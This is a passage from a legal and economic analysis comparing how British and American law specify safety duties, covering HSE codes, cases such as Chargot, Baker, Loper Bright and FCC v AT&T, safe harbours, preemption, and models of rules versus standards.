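When officials know enough to set a numerical threshold, ministers can put it in a regulation. Under the 2005 noise regulations, for example, employers must provide ear protectors to anyone whose exposure averages 85 decibels or more over a working day. For many other hazards, HSE uses an approved code of practice, which it can issue with a minister's consent after consulting the people affected.

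Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer commits no offence merely by ignoring an approved code. But if prosecutors prove that the employer departed from a relevant provision, the criminal court must treat that part of the case as proved unless the employer shows that it met the legal requirement in some other way. For example, HSE's approved code on legionella, a bacterium that can spread through water systems, calls for a written scheme to control it. A hotel without one would have to satisfy the court that it had controlled the bacteria by other means.

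A firm with a better method can therefore use it, but must be ready to justify it. Section 17 gives no matching protection to a firm that follows the code, although HSE tells employers that following it is enough on the matters it covers. HSE's ordinary guidance has less legal force than a code, but inspectors use it as evidence of good practice. HSE normally asks first whether a firm has adopted established good practice, and turns to calculations like the one above mainly when no such practice exists.

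In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE added numerical limits. It suggested that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is intolerable for workers, whatever it would cost to reduce. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who usually have not chosen the risk. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either group. Between these limits, firms must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated chance exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year.

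The limits for individuals decide few ordinary cases. HSE (2026) reports that farming, forestry and fishing, the most dangerous main sector, had 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2025/26, or about 1 in 12,400. The average for all work was 0.37 per 100,000, or about 1 in 270,000. Some jobs are far more dangerous than their sector's average, but most work evidently falls between the two limits, where *Edwards* applies and someone has to make a judgment.

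An inspector often decides what the duty requires. Inspectors can issue an improvement notice, which gives a firm a deadline for putting something right, or a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work. An employer can appeal against either to an employment tribunal. HSE issued about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibition notices in 2024/25. Each notice sets out what the duty requires at one workplace, usually before anyone gets hurt.

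### What the prosecution must prove

When HSE prosecutes in England and Wales, magistrates hear the less serious cases, and juries try most of the others that defendants contest. Injured workers cannot sue for breach of the general duties, so they sue in negligence, normally before a judge alone. In a prosecution, section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 an MP asked the government to put that burden on the prosecution, but the minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). Employers also know their own costs and methods, which prosecutors would struggle to reconstruct. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held that the reversed burden was compatible with the presumption of innocence, which appeared to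 settle conflicting lower-court decisions on the section, according to the law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords decided how much prosecutors must prove before the burden shifts to the defendant. Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a building site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause, though they found shortcomings in how the firms managed safety. A jury convicted Riley's employer, the main contractor and a director. On appeal, the defendants argued that prosecutors should have had to prove particular failings and that the jurors should have had to agree on which ones, according to *Chargot Limited*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 9 St John Street.

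The House of Lords unanimously rejected both arguments. Lord Hope reasoned that the Act requires employers to achieve a result. Once prosecutors prove that workers faced a material risk, the employer has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors (2008)* (2008) adds that prosecutors must still give defendants fair notice of the case against them.

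American law, unlike British law, puts the burden on the regulator. To win a general duty case, OSHA must identify a feasible precaution that the employer failed to take. A British jury can convict without settling on any precaution. This makes it easier to punish a careless firm whose accident left no witnesses, but other firms can learn less from the verdict. Most defendants plead guilty, which leaves even fewer reasoned decisions. Employers learn what the duty requires mainly from HSE's publications and inspectors.

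Appeal judges have set some limits on the duty. Lord Hope said that the Act covers material risks and does not aim to create a risk-free environment. Earlier in 2008 the Court of Appeal had quashed a headteacher's conviction over a three-year-old who jumped from playground steps, because the risk was an ordinary part of childhood. In the *HTM* case, which CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* discusses, the same court let an employer rely on how foreseeable a danger was to argue that it had done what was reasonably practicable.

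### Relying on an official noise code

An employer that follows official advice can still injure people. Mrs Baker began work at a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire in 1971, aged 15. For 18 years she worked in noise of about 85 to 86 decibels, which slightly damaged her hearing. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice with a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The scale is logarithmic, so 90 decibels carries about three times as much sound energy as 85. The code warned that its limits would not remove all risk.

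In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court decided whether Baker's employer could rely on that code. It was not an approved code under the 1974 Act, so section 17 did not apply. Baker sued in negligence and under the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The trial judge dismissed her claim. The Court of Appeal held that the employer should have provided ear protection from January 1978, and awarded her two-thirds of £5,000.

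The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance, for the majority, held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. The code was clear and official, and an employer with average knowledge could follow it until the late 1980s, when the terms of a new European directive became widely known. The majority allowed two years to introduce ear protection, and so held such an employer liable from 1 January 1990. Lords Kerr and Clarke, dissenting, thought that by 1976 the code and other published material had shown that some workers would lose hearing below 90 decibels, and that ear protection was affordable.

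The code's warning supports the dissenters. But if employers could not rely on a precise official figure, they would have little reason to plan around one. The majority gave the code much of the effect of a safe harbour, though Parliament had never made it one, and workers suffered the consequences of an outdated figure.

Two companies lost that protection because they knew more. In December 1982 the works study department at Pretty Polly, a hosiery maker, circulated a table putting the risk of hearing damage at 85 decibels at 1 per cent after five years and 10 per cent after forty. Courtaulds, a textile group, had opposed a stricter European limit because of its cost, without denying that the noise was harmful. The judges held that both firms had a duty to act from the beginning of 1985. The trial judge admitted that it was "not attractive" for firms with safety departments to be worse off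 than ignorant ones, but thought this inevitable when liability depends on knowledge. American punitive damages give firms a similar reason not to study their own risks. The 1974 Act weakens that incentive somewhat, because its regulations require employers to assess risks and a prosecuted firm without an assessment will struggle to prove its defence.

*Baker* also cast doubt on the *Edwards* test. The Court of Appeal had said that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is at least substantially disproportionate to the risk. Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. His remark did not decide the case and concerned the 1961 Act. HSE still uses gross disproportion, but Elliott and Appleby also note in *Legislation and proportionality* that its test comes from a civil case older than the 1974 Act. It is still not fully settled whether an employer must take a precaution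 that costs more than the harm it would prevent.

### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British duty too weak. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning practicability. Britain and Ireland had asked for a reference to it, but the other governments refused. In 2005 the Commission sued Britain, arguing that an employer should remain responsible for any accident at work, except in the unforeseeable or exceptional circumstances that the directive lists. It also objected that the British test takes the cost of precautions into account, although under the directive's preamble safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations.

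In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case. On liability, the judges held that the directive imposes a general duty of safety but does not require governments to make employers pay, or to punish them, for accidents that were not their fault. The rejected British proposal did not change this, because it was meant to deal with common-law judges who would read an absolute duty literally. On the extent of the duty, the Commission accepted that employers need not eliminate all risk and might even decide that some risks were too small to need any precaution. It never explained what its supposedly absolute duty required beyond that, so it had not proved that the British version required less.

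HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) presented the result as an endorsement of the phrase, but the Court decided only that the Commission had not proved its case. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007) reported that European trade unions feared employers could now limit safety on financial grounds. The British government had told the judges that British courts ignore an employer's own finances, so a struggling firm must meet the same standard as a rich one. HSE also observed that courts in some other countries apply absolute wording flexibly. France's highest civil court did so in 2015 with employers' obligation to achieve safety.

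### Deaths, prosecutions and what explains them

HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 126 workers killed in accidents in 2025/26, down from 217 twenty years earlier and 495 in 1981. Outside the pandemic years, no year on record has had fewer deaths, though the rate is now falling more slowly. In 2003 Britain had 1.1 deaths per 100,000 workers, against an average of 2.5 in the fifteen countries then in the European Union. HSE's new comparison with 35 countries also places Britain among the safest, but it uses statistical models, and HSE warns against treating the results as definitive.

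Those figures do not show that a general duty works better than detailed rules. Sirrs (2015) cites official figures showing that the death rate among factory workers fell by about three-quarters between 1901–10 and 1961–70, under the system that Robens condemned. Mining and heavy industry have since shrunk, which also affects comparisons over time. HSE attributes part of the difference between England's death rate and the higher rates in Scotland and Wales to the kinds of work people do. Many detailed regulations have also applied alongside the general duty, so nobody can isolate its effect.

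The death count also omits most work-related deaths, because it excludes road accidents and disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to chemicals and dust causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer. Many of the victims were exposed before the Act existed, so these deaths do not show that it failed either.

HSE brings few prosecutions. According to the law firm Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), HSE reported 250 in the year to July 2026, with a conviction rate of 88 per cent and £34.5 million in fines. In 2024/25 it completed 246, with a conviction rate of 96 per cent. British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* (2023) reports 361 for 2018/19, so the number has fallen by almost a third. HMCPSI (2025), the inspectorate for public prosecutions, found that HSE was prosecuting the right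 people and companies. One would expect high conviction rates when HSE chooses strong cases and defendants must prove that they could not reasonably have done more, so the rates are weak evidence of whether employers could have known in advance what the duty required.

### What the arrangement depends on

A vague duty can guide employers if accidents are common enough for everyone to learn what goes wrong. HSE (2025) estimates that 680,000 people were injured at work in 2024/25. Falls from a height have been the main cause of workplace death in almost every year since at least 2001/02, so builders and inspectors both know what a careful firm does about scaffolding. HSE, the regulator, also has enough specialists to turn that experience into codes and to recognise a bad site. Its inspectors made 16,800 visits on their own initiative in 2022/23. They see the same problems repeatedly, and large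 employers deal with HSE for decades, so a firm that misjudges the duty will often receive a notice before it faces a jury.

The arrangement is weaker when harm is slow to appear. Mrs Baker's employer could follow the 1972 noise code for almost two decades because no single incident forced anyone to revise it. The arrangement is weaker still for rare disasters, since a firm can run a dangerous plant for years without an accident and without learning whether its precautions are adequate. Detailed rules do not solve that problem either. Britain had detailed regulations and a certification scheme for offshore platforms in 1988, when an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. The public inquiry criticised that approach. Since the 1990s operators have had to submit a safety case, a document showing that they have identified the major hazards and controlled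 the risks, and they may not operate until the regulator accepts it.

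## How far a regulator's specification binds courts and juries

Parliament set the legal weight of Britain's approved codes of practice, but Congress has set no similar general rule for American agencies. The weight of an agency's decision there depends on whether a judge is reviewing a regulation, the government is seeking a penalty, or an injured person is suing for damages.

### Judges and vague statutory words

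For forty years, federal judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even when they would have read the statute differently. Lawyers called this *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency treat a whole industrial plant as a single source of pollution. The Court ended the practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a suit by fishing businesses that objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which a court reviewing an agency's action must "decide all relevant questions of law". The meaning of a vague word is such a question, so judges must find its best meaning themselves.

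Judges may still consult the agency's reading of a statute, which carries more weight if it dates from the time of the statute and has not changed since. An agency that reverses its reading with each change of government, as OSHA proposed to do with the general duty clause in 2025, loses much of that extra weight. Judges also still defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices.

*Loper Bright* makes an exception where Congress gives an agency discretion over what a word requires, and this exception covers much of safety law. Sometimes Congress gives that discretion expressly. For example, licensed nuclear firms must report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the statute leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase. In other statutes, Congress lets an agency regulate within limits set by a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".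 The judge then decides how far the agency's power extends and whether the agency reasoned properly, but leaves the choice within those limits to the agency.

A flexible word such as "reasonable" gives an agency discretion only if it describes a power that Congress gave the agency. Suppose a statute requires firms to take "reasonable care" and lets an agency sue those that do not, but gives the agency no power to write rules. On the reasoning of *Loper Bright*, the agency's view of reasonable care is then only an argument to put to the court.

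*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), a study for an advocacy group that supports regulation, covers 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 per cent. An earlier study put their success rate under *Chevron* at about 77 per cent. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which the court thought the statute's words were clear.

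Those last two figures do not prove that agencies win because of a delegation, since a judge who already favours the agency has a reason to find one. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working*, a reply from opponents of deference, warns that determined judges could use the exception to bring *Chevron* back. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, also think the passage arguably echoes *Chevron*.

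Even an express delegation may have narrow limits. Roberts's examples of such delegations included a wage law that exempts workers who provide "companionship services", as the labor secretary defines the terms. The secretary had used that power to deny the exemption to companies that employ carers and send them to clients. According to *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright* (Walker and Corcoran, 2026), Judge John Bush concluded that the secretary had exceeded that power, because none of the terms in the exemption concerned who the employer was.

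### The benzene case

OSHA's power to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" standards rests on the kind of flexible wording Roberts described. In 1980, though, the U.S. Supreme Court restricted what OSHA could require under those words when it threw out the agency's limit on benzene.

Benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about the danger at 10 and relied instead on a general policy of setting limits for substances that cause cancer as low as industry could achieve, unless somebody proved that a safe level existed. The government's lawyers argued that the Act required workplaces as close to risk-free as employers could make them without ruining whole industries.

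Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned in the lead opinion that a workplace can be "safe" without being "risk-free", just as driving a car can be safe despite some risk. OSHA therefore had to show, before issuing any standard, that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk and that a change in practice would reduce it. It did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability. Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour will be fatal.

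The two illustrations differ by a factor of a million, and the benzene figures fell between them. Industry witnesses had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Each worker's risk of death would then be at most 1 in 90,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA had rejected this estimate without offering its own, although its rule would cost employers $266 million for equipment and at least $187 million in first-year running costs, and would reduce exposure for only about 35,000 people.

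In the case, no majority of the justices agreed on how much discretion Congress could give OSHA. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency. Justice Lewis Powell would also have required OSHA to show that the costs were reasonably related to the benefits. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court rejected that requirement for toxic substances.

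OSHA adopted the benzene limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, so workers got its protection nine years after the agency first set it. The significant-risk test had required OSHA to justify the limit, and the agency did so with an estimate of the leukaemia risk far above the industry's.

### Penalties and the right to a jury

A regulation that survives review still has to be enforced against particular firms, often with fines. The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal "Suits at common law." In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sought civil penalties under the Clean Water Act from a Virginia property developer who had filled in wetlands. The Supreme Court compared the suit to the old action for debt, which juries had tried, and held that a jury must decide whether the developer had broken the law but that the judge could set the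 penalty.

*Tull* did not settle whether an agency could avoid a jury by imposing the penalty itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged George Jarkesy, a fund manager who had raised about $24 million, with misleading his investors. It tried the case before its own officials and ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the penalty was "all but dispositive" because its purpose was to punish, and only the common-law courts had imposed fines as punishment. The SEC's charge also closely resembled the common-law wrong of fraud.

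In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the justices had allowed OSHA penalties without a jury. Roberts distinguished that case by the kind of duty involved. OSHA's trench regulations, for example, allowed a vertical wall in solid rock but required a slope of 63 degrees in compacted angular gravel and 26 degrees in loose, rounded sand. Roberts compared them to a detailed building code and said they did not come from the common law. He left open whether *Atlas Roofing* is still good law.

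On this reasoning, an agency's power to punish without a jury is strongest where the duty is most specific. A general duty to act reasonably is much closer to negligence, which juries have always tried. OSHA's general duty clause is hard to classify. Congress devised its phrase "recognized hazards", but the government has to prove that a precaution was feasible, much as an injured claimant would. The Supreme Court has not decided whether penalties under the clause require a jury.

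### A penalty that nobody has to pay

The next case concerned the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) requirement that carriers take "reasonable measures" to protect customers' location data. Until 2019 AT&T and Verizon sold their customers' approximate locations through intermediaries to businesses such as roadside assistance services. In 2018 reporters revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained people's locations by uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC found that both companies had failed to take reasonable measures and assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon.

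In the Fifth Circuit's *AT&T, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan compared the FCC's case to a negligence claim. The FCC had judged AT&T's conduct solely on whether it was reasonable. For example, it found it unreasonable for the company to leave intermediaries to enforce safeguards. Duncan held that AT&T was entitled to a jury and threw out the penalty. A court in New York ruled against Verizon.

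The justices sided with the FCC by eight votes to one on June 4, 2026. According to the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the procedure works as follows:

1. The FCC sends the company a notice with its allegations, and the company replies in writing.
2. The FCC issues an order that finds the company liable and states a penalty.
3. The company may pay and appeal. An appeal court then reviews the order on the FCC's record, without a jury.
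4. If the company does not pay, the Department of Justice has five years in which it may sue to collect, but it does not have to.
5. If it sues, the company gets a de novo trial, with a jury if it wants one.

Roberts reasoned that the order creates no duty to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, no interest accrues, and the agency may not hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. At the trial, "it is as if the Commission never found any facts at all", and the company can also dispute the FCC's reading of the law. The Seventh Amendment requires only that the jury make the final decision before anyone must pay. Since this was enough to decide the case, Roberts did not discuss whether failing to take reasonable measures resembles negligence. Other companies can still make Duncan's comparison to negligence, but they can no longer rely on his judgment.

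Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about future cases but thought the two carriers deserved another chance. The FCC had ordered them to pay within thirty days, and when they paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial under this procedure. Some courts had also refused to hear legal objections in collection suits.

Under the ruling, the FCC can still explain, in a reasoned order, what it thinks careful protection of location data involves. Other carriers can learn from that explanation, but a jury can reject it without giving reasons. The FCC may still have considerable influence in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) points out that a company that refuses to pay may wait years and never get a trial, while the finding against it is on the public record. Paying also ends the matter sooner than a trial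 with expert witnesses and appeals.

Other agencies have similar powers. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes that a brief in the case listed at least eleven other federal statutes with comparable procedures, and suggests that Congress could copy the design. Copying it would make agencies more dependent on the Department of Justice, whose lawyers might decline a case for lack of time or evidence. The Seventh Amendment right to a jury concerns money. It gives a company little help against an order to fix its security, because courts of equity historically ordered people to change their conduct without a jury.

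### California's judge-only penalties

The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, so each state's constitution determines who tries a penalty case. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), California prosecutors sued a company that sold mortgage payment plans, alleging that its advertising misled customers. They sought penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws. An appeal court followed *Tull* and held that the company had a right to a jury on liability.

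The California Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that a judge alone decides both liability and the penalty under those two laws. It reasoned partly that applying a ban as broad as the one on "unfair" business practices requires weighing many considerations, as judges in courts of equity traditionally did. The Fifth Circuit later treated a similarly open word, "reasonable," as a sign that a dispute belonged to a jury.

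A state prosecutor who uses the unfair competition law therefore gets a reasoned decision from a judge, which an appeal court can review and other firms can read. The defendant loses whatever protection a jury might have offered against an overzealous official. Because the court's reasoning depended on these particular statutes, defendants could still have a right to a jury under other California laws with civil penalties.

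### Breaking a safety rule as proof of negligence

The agency is usually not a party to an injured person's suit for damages, but its rules may determine much of the outcome. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety statute without excuse is negligent, and the jury does not consider whether the conduct was reasonable anyway.

The classic case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). Martin was driving a buggy at night near Tarrytown, New York, without the lights that a state law required, when a car came round a curve and killed him. The trial judge let jurors treat the missing lights as some evidence of carelessness, and they found for Martin's widow. New York's highest court ruled for the driver of the car. Cardozo, then a judge of that court, wrote that the omission was negligence in itself and that jurors have "no dispensing power" to relax a duty the legislature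 has imposed. He left the driver's care to a jury in *Pokora* fourteen years later, but he was more willing to take the question from jurors when legislators had already answered it.

Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits negligence per se to statutes designed to prevent the type of accident that happened, and to victims the statute was meant to protect. An English case from 1874 illustrates the first limit. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading between animals, so the sheep's owner could not rely on the breach.

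Courts also excuse some violations of safety rules. In a 1939 New York case, a brother and sister were walking on the side of a highway where a statute barred pedestrians, because traffic on the other side was much heavier. A car struck them from behind. The court decided that legislators could not have meant people to obey a safety rule when obeying it was more dangerous than breaking it. Judges therefore keep some power to adjust even a precise rule to the facts.

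Negligence per se helps a claimant only if the rule is specific. If a statute requires only "reasonable care", proving that the defendant broke it means proving negligence in the ordinary way. The effect of an agency's rule also varies by state. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence, but breaking an agency regulation is only evidence of it. Congress specified that the Occupational Safety and Health Act does not change employers' liability under state law, and many courts therefore treat an OSHA violation as evidence for the jury to weigh.

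### Why compliance is not normally a defence

Under section 16 of the *Restatement*, complying with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that a careful defendant would have done more. A defendant is not negligent, however, for omitting a precaution that the statute forbids.

The usual reason for not treating compliance with a regulation as a complete defence is that legislators and agencies set minimum requirements for ordinary conditions and are slow to update them. If compliance were a complete defence, a firm that learned of a new danger could ignore it until the agency acted, and an industry could extend its own immunity by delaying new rules.

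Firms can also reasonably complain that a jury hearing from one injured person can in effect impose a precaution the regulator considered and rejected because it would create other dangers or cost too much, and that juries in different states may disagree. The complaint is strongest when the regulator examined the precaution and weakest when the rule doesn't address it. The *Restatement* leaves it to the jury to tell these situations apart, with the regulator's reasons as evidence.

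### Safe harbours

Legislators who want more certainty can write a safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from liability if it complies with a stated rule, code or audit. Ohio adopted one for data breaches in 2018. A company sued by customers over poor security has a defence if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Some AI bills also include safe harbours.

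The protection can be weaker or stronger than Ohio's. Connecticut's 2021 law, also for data breaches, shields companies only from punitive damages. In Texas, a manufacturer that met a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable, but the claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. Michigan went furthest, and from 1996 barred most claims against makers of drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. Legislators repealed the law in 2023 after years of complaints that patients had no remedy.

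A safe harbour more often moves the vague question than removes it. In Ohio, a jury no longer asks whether the company's security was reasonable, but somebody must still decide whether its programme "reasonably" conformed to the framework. As in an ordinary negligence case, the claimant's expert will identify something the company neglected, here a part of the framework. A safe harbour based on a numerical limit would avoid the vague question, but the limit may be wrong, as the official noise limit was in *Baker*.

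### When federal law displaces the claim

Federal law can also block a damages claim altogether through preemption. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Negligence is mostly state law, so a federal rule may displace a state jury's view of reasonable care.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose when a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had approved the catheter after its most demanding review, which took officials an average of 1,200 hours per device. A 1976 statute barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that a jury's finding of negligence would be such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient a design has hurt but not those it has helped,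 whereas the FDA has to consider both. Riegel could still have sued on the ground that Medtronic had violated the FDA's requirements. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away patients' remedies in a law prompted by injuries from a contraceptive device.

A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician named Diana Levine won against a drug maker. She had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved a label that warned of the danger without forbidding the method. The jury found the warning too weak and awarded Levine about $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Congress had never written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA's permission.

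In 2006 the FDA announced that its approval of a label barred suits like Levine's. The Supreme Court gave that statement no weight, because the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving the public a chance to comment. A drug maker can still win by showing that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. In 2019 the Court held that the judge decides this question, because the answer depends on the legal effect of the agency's decisions.

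A regulator's specification is the most that a jury can demand only if Congress has made it so, either expressly or by leaving a firm unable to satisfy both the regulator and the jury. Thorough regulation is not enough by itself. The federal government has almost exclusive control of nuclear safety, yet in 1984 the Supreme Court held by five to four that federal law did not bar a jury's $10 million punitive award against Kerr-McGee. Plutonium from the company's Oklahoma plant had contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker. The majority found that Congress had assumed that people injured by radiation could sue, and accepted the tension between federal control and state damages.

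| Situation | Who has the last word |
|---|---|
| An agency interprets a vague statute that gives it no power to define the words | The judge |
| Congress lets the agency define a term or regulate as "appropriate" | The agency, within limits that the judge sets |
| A federal agency wants a penalty for conduct resembling a common-law wrong | The jury on liability; the judge can set the amount |
| A firm refuses to pay a non-binding FCC penalty | The jury, if the Department of Justice sues |
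| California prosecutors seek penalties under the unfair competition law | The judge |
| An injured person sues a firm that broke a specific safety statute without excuse | The legislature on carelessness; the jury on causation and damages |
| An injured person sues a firm that obeyed every rule | The jury, unless a safe harbour applies |
| Federal law preempts the injured person's claim | The federal regulator |

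## The costs of specifying before and after harm

A regulator who writes a safety rule pays once, before any accident, to work out what the rule should require. Under a duty of reasonable care, lawyers and experts do this expensive work after an accident, and again after the next one. Economists have compared the costs of the two approaches and their effects on firms that may never go to court.

### Rules cost more to write, standards more to apply

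Kaplow started from the costs of using rules and standards. Officials who write a rule have to study the hazard and decide what conduct to require, whereas legislators can enact the words "reasonable care" with little work. The cost of a standard comes later, when firms try to predict how a court would judge their conduct and when courts have to decide cases.

Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write. A trial under the rule costs $0.1 million, because the court only has to decide whether the firm complied. A trial under a vague standard costs $1 million, because experts also argue about what a careful firm would have done. The rule saves $0.9 million per trial, so it pays for itself at the twelfth trial.

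If the first court's answer bound every later court, one trial would turn a standard into a rule, at a cost of $1 million instead of $10 million. German judges did something like this for icy pavements. American jury verdicts cannot bind later courts, and they are rare. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball observes that nearly all injury suits end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce no findings of fact or precedents.

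Legal advice may cost more than trials. Suppose that firms make 1,000 decisions that need legal advice, and that the advice costs $50,000 each time under the standard and $10,000 under the rule. The rule then saves $40 million even with no trials, and covers the cost of writing it after 250 decisions. Some firms will not pay $50,000 to learn what a court might require, and will act without knowing. Kaplow therefore expected conduct to follow a published rule more closely than a standard that a court specifies afterwards.

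When a legislature chooses whether to specify a safety duty before harm occurs, how often firms face the safety decision matters more than how often it ends in an accident. But the legislature pays to write the rule at the start, and it wastes that money if few firms ever take up the activity.

### Too much care or too little

Uncertainty about a standard can also make firms either more or less careful. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, models a firm that must choose its level of care before it knows what level a court will require.

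In an invented example, an accident would do 100 of harm, and the firm can spend 0, 4, 8 or 9 on preventing it. The total cost to society, spending plus expected harm, is lowest when the firm spends 8. If the firm knew that a court would demand exactly 8, it would spend 8 and owe nothing. The table gives the firm's expected costs when it can only estimate the chance that a court will find it negligent after an accident. It covers two courts, one that is much less likely to find negligence as care increases and an erratic one whose decisions change little with extra care.

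| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Society's cost | Chance of liability, responsive court | Firm's cost | Chance of liability, erratic court | Firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 100% | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| 4 | 10% | 14 | 100% | 14 | 60% | 10 |
| 8 | 5% | 13 | 50% | 10.5 | 50% | 10.5 |
| 9 | 4.8% | 13.8 | 10% | 9.48 | 48% | 11.3 |

The firm spends 9 when it faces the responsive court. The last unit of spending prevents only 0.2 of expected harm, but it cuts the firm's expected damages by about 2 because it makes a finding of negligence much less likely. When it faces the erratic court, the firm spends 4. Raising that to 8 would reduce expected harm by 5 but the firm's expected damages by only 3.5, which is less than the extra 4 in spending.

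In general, let *p* be the chance of an accident and *F* the chance of liability if one happens. A little more care lowers both. The firm gets only the fraction *F* of the benefit from the fall in *p*, which makes it too careless, but it gets the whole benefit from the fall in *F*, which makes it too careful. Starting from the level of care that is best for society, the firm will want to do more if

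*p* × (fall in *F*) > (1 − *F*) × (fall in *p*)

and less if the inequality runs the other way.

Calfee and Craswell showed that a court's mistakes do not cancel out even if it errs equally often in each direction. When errors are spread evenly around the best level of care, firms usually take too much care. They are most likely to take too little when the best level of care would reduce the risk almost to zero. Errors can hardly be spread evenly in that case, because a court cannot require a firm to reduce risk below zero.

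In such cases it is more natural to treat errors as multiples, with courts as likely to tolerate twice the right level of risk as half of it. If these errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the inequality implies that the effects balance when courts come within a factor of about 2.2 of the right level two-thirds of the time. Courts induce too much care if they are more accurate than that, and too little if they are less accurate. After thousands of falls from scaffolds, builders can probably predict a court's view within that margin, but experts on a disaster that has never happened can disagree about its probability by a factor of ten.

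Raising damages corrects carelessness when the court is erratic, where an increase of 20 per cent would lead the firm to spend 8. When the court is responsive, no multiplier works, because damages low enough to stop the firm from spending 9 would make it spend 4 or nothing. A judge would also need to know how likely the firm had thought liability was at levels of care it did not choose.

Legislators can try to change the standard instead. In the model, more demanding wording usually makes firms more careful, though by less than the standard rises. But Calfee and Craswell conceded that very little was known about how changing the legal standard, which jurors often receive as an instruction from the judge, affects the spread of verdicts. This gap is a concern for anyone negotiating over whether a statute says "reasonable" or "all reasonable".

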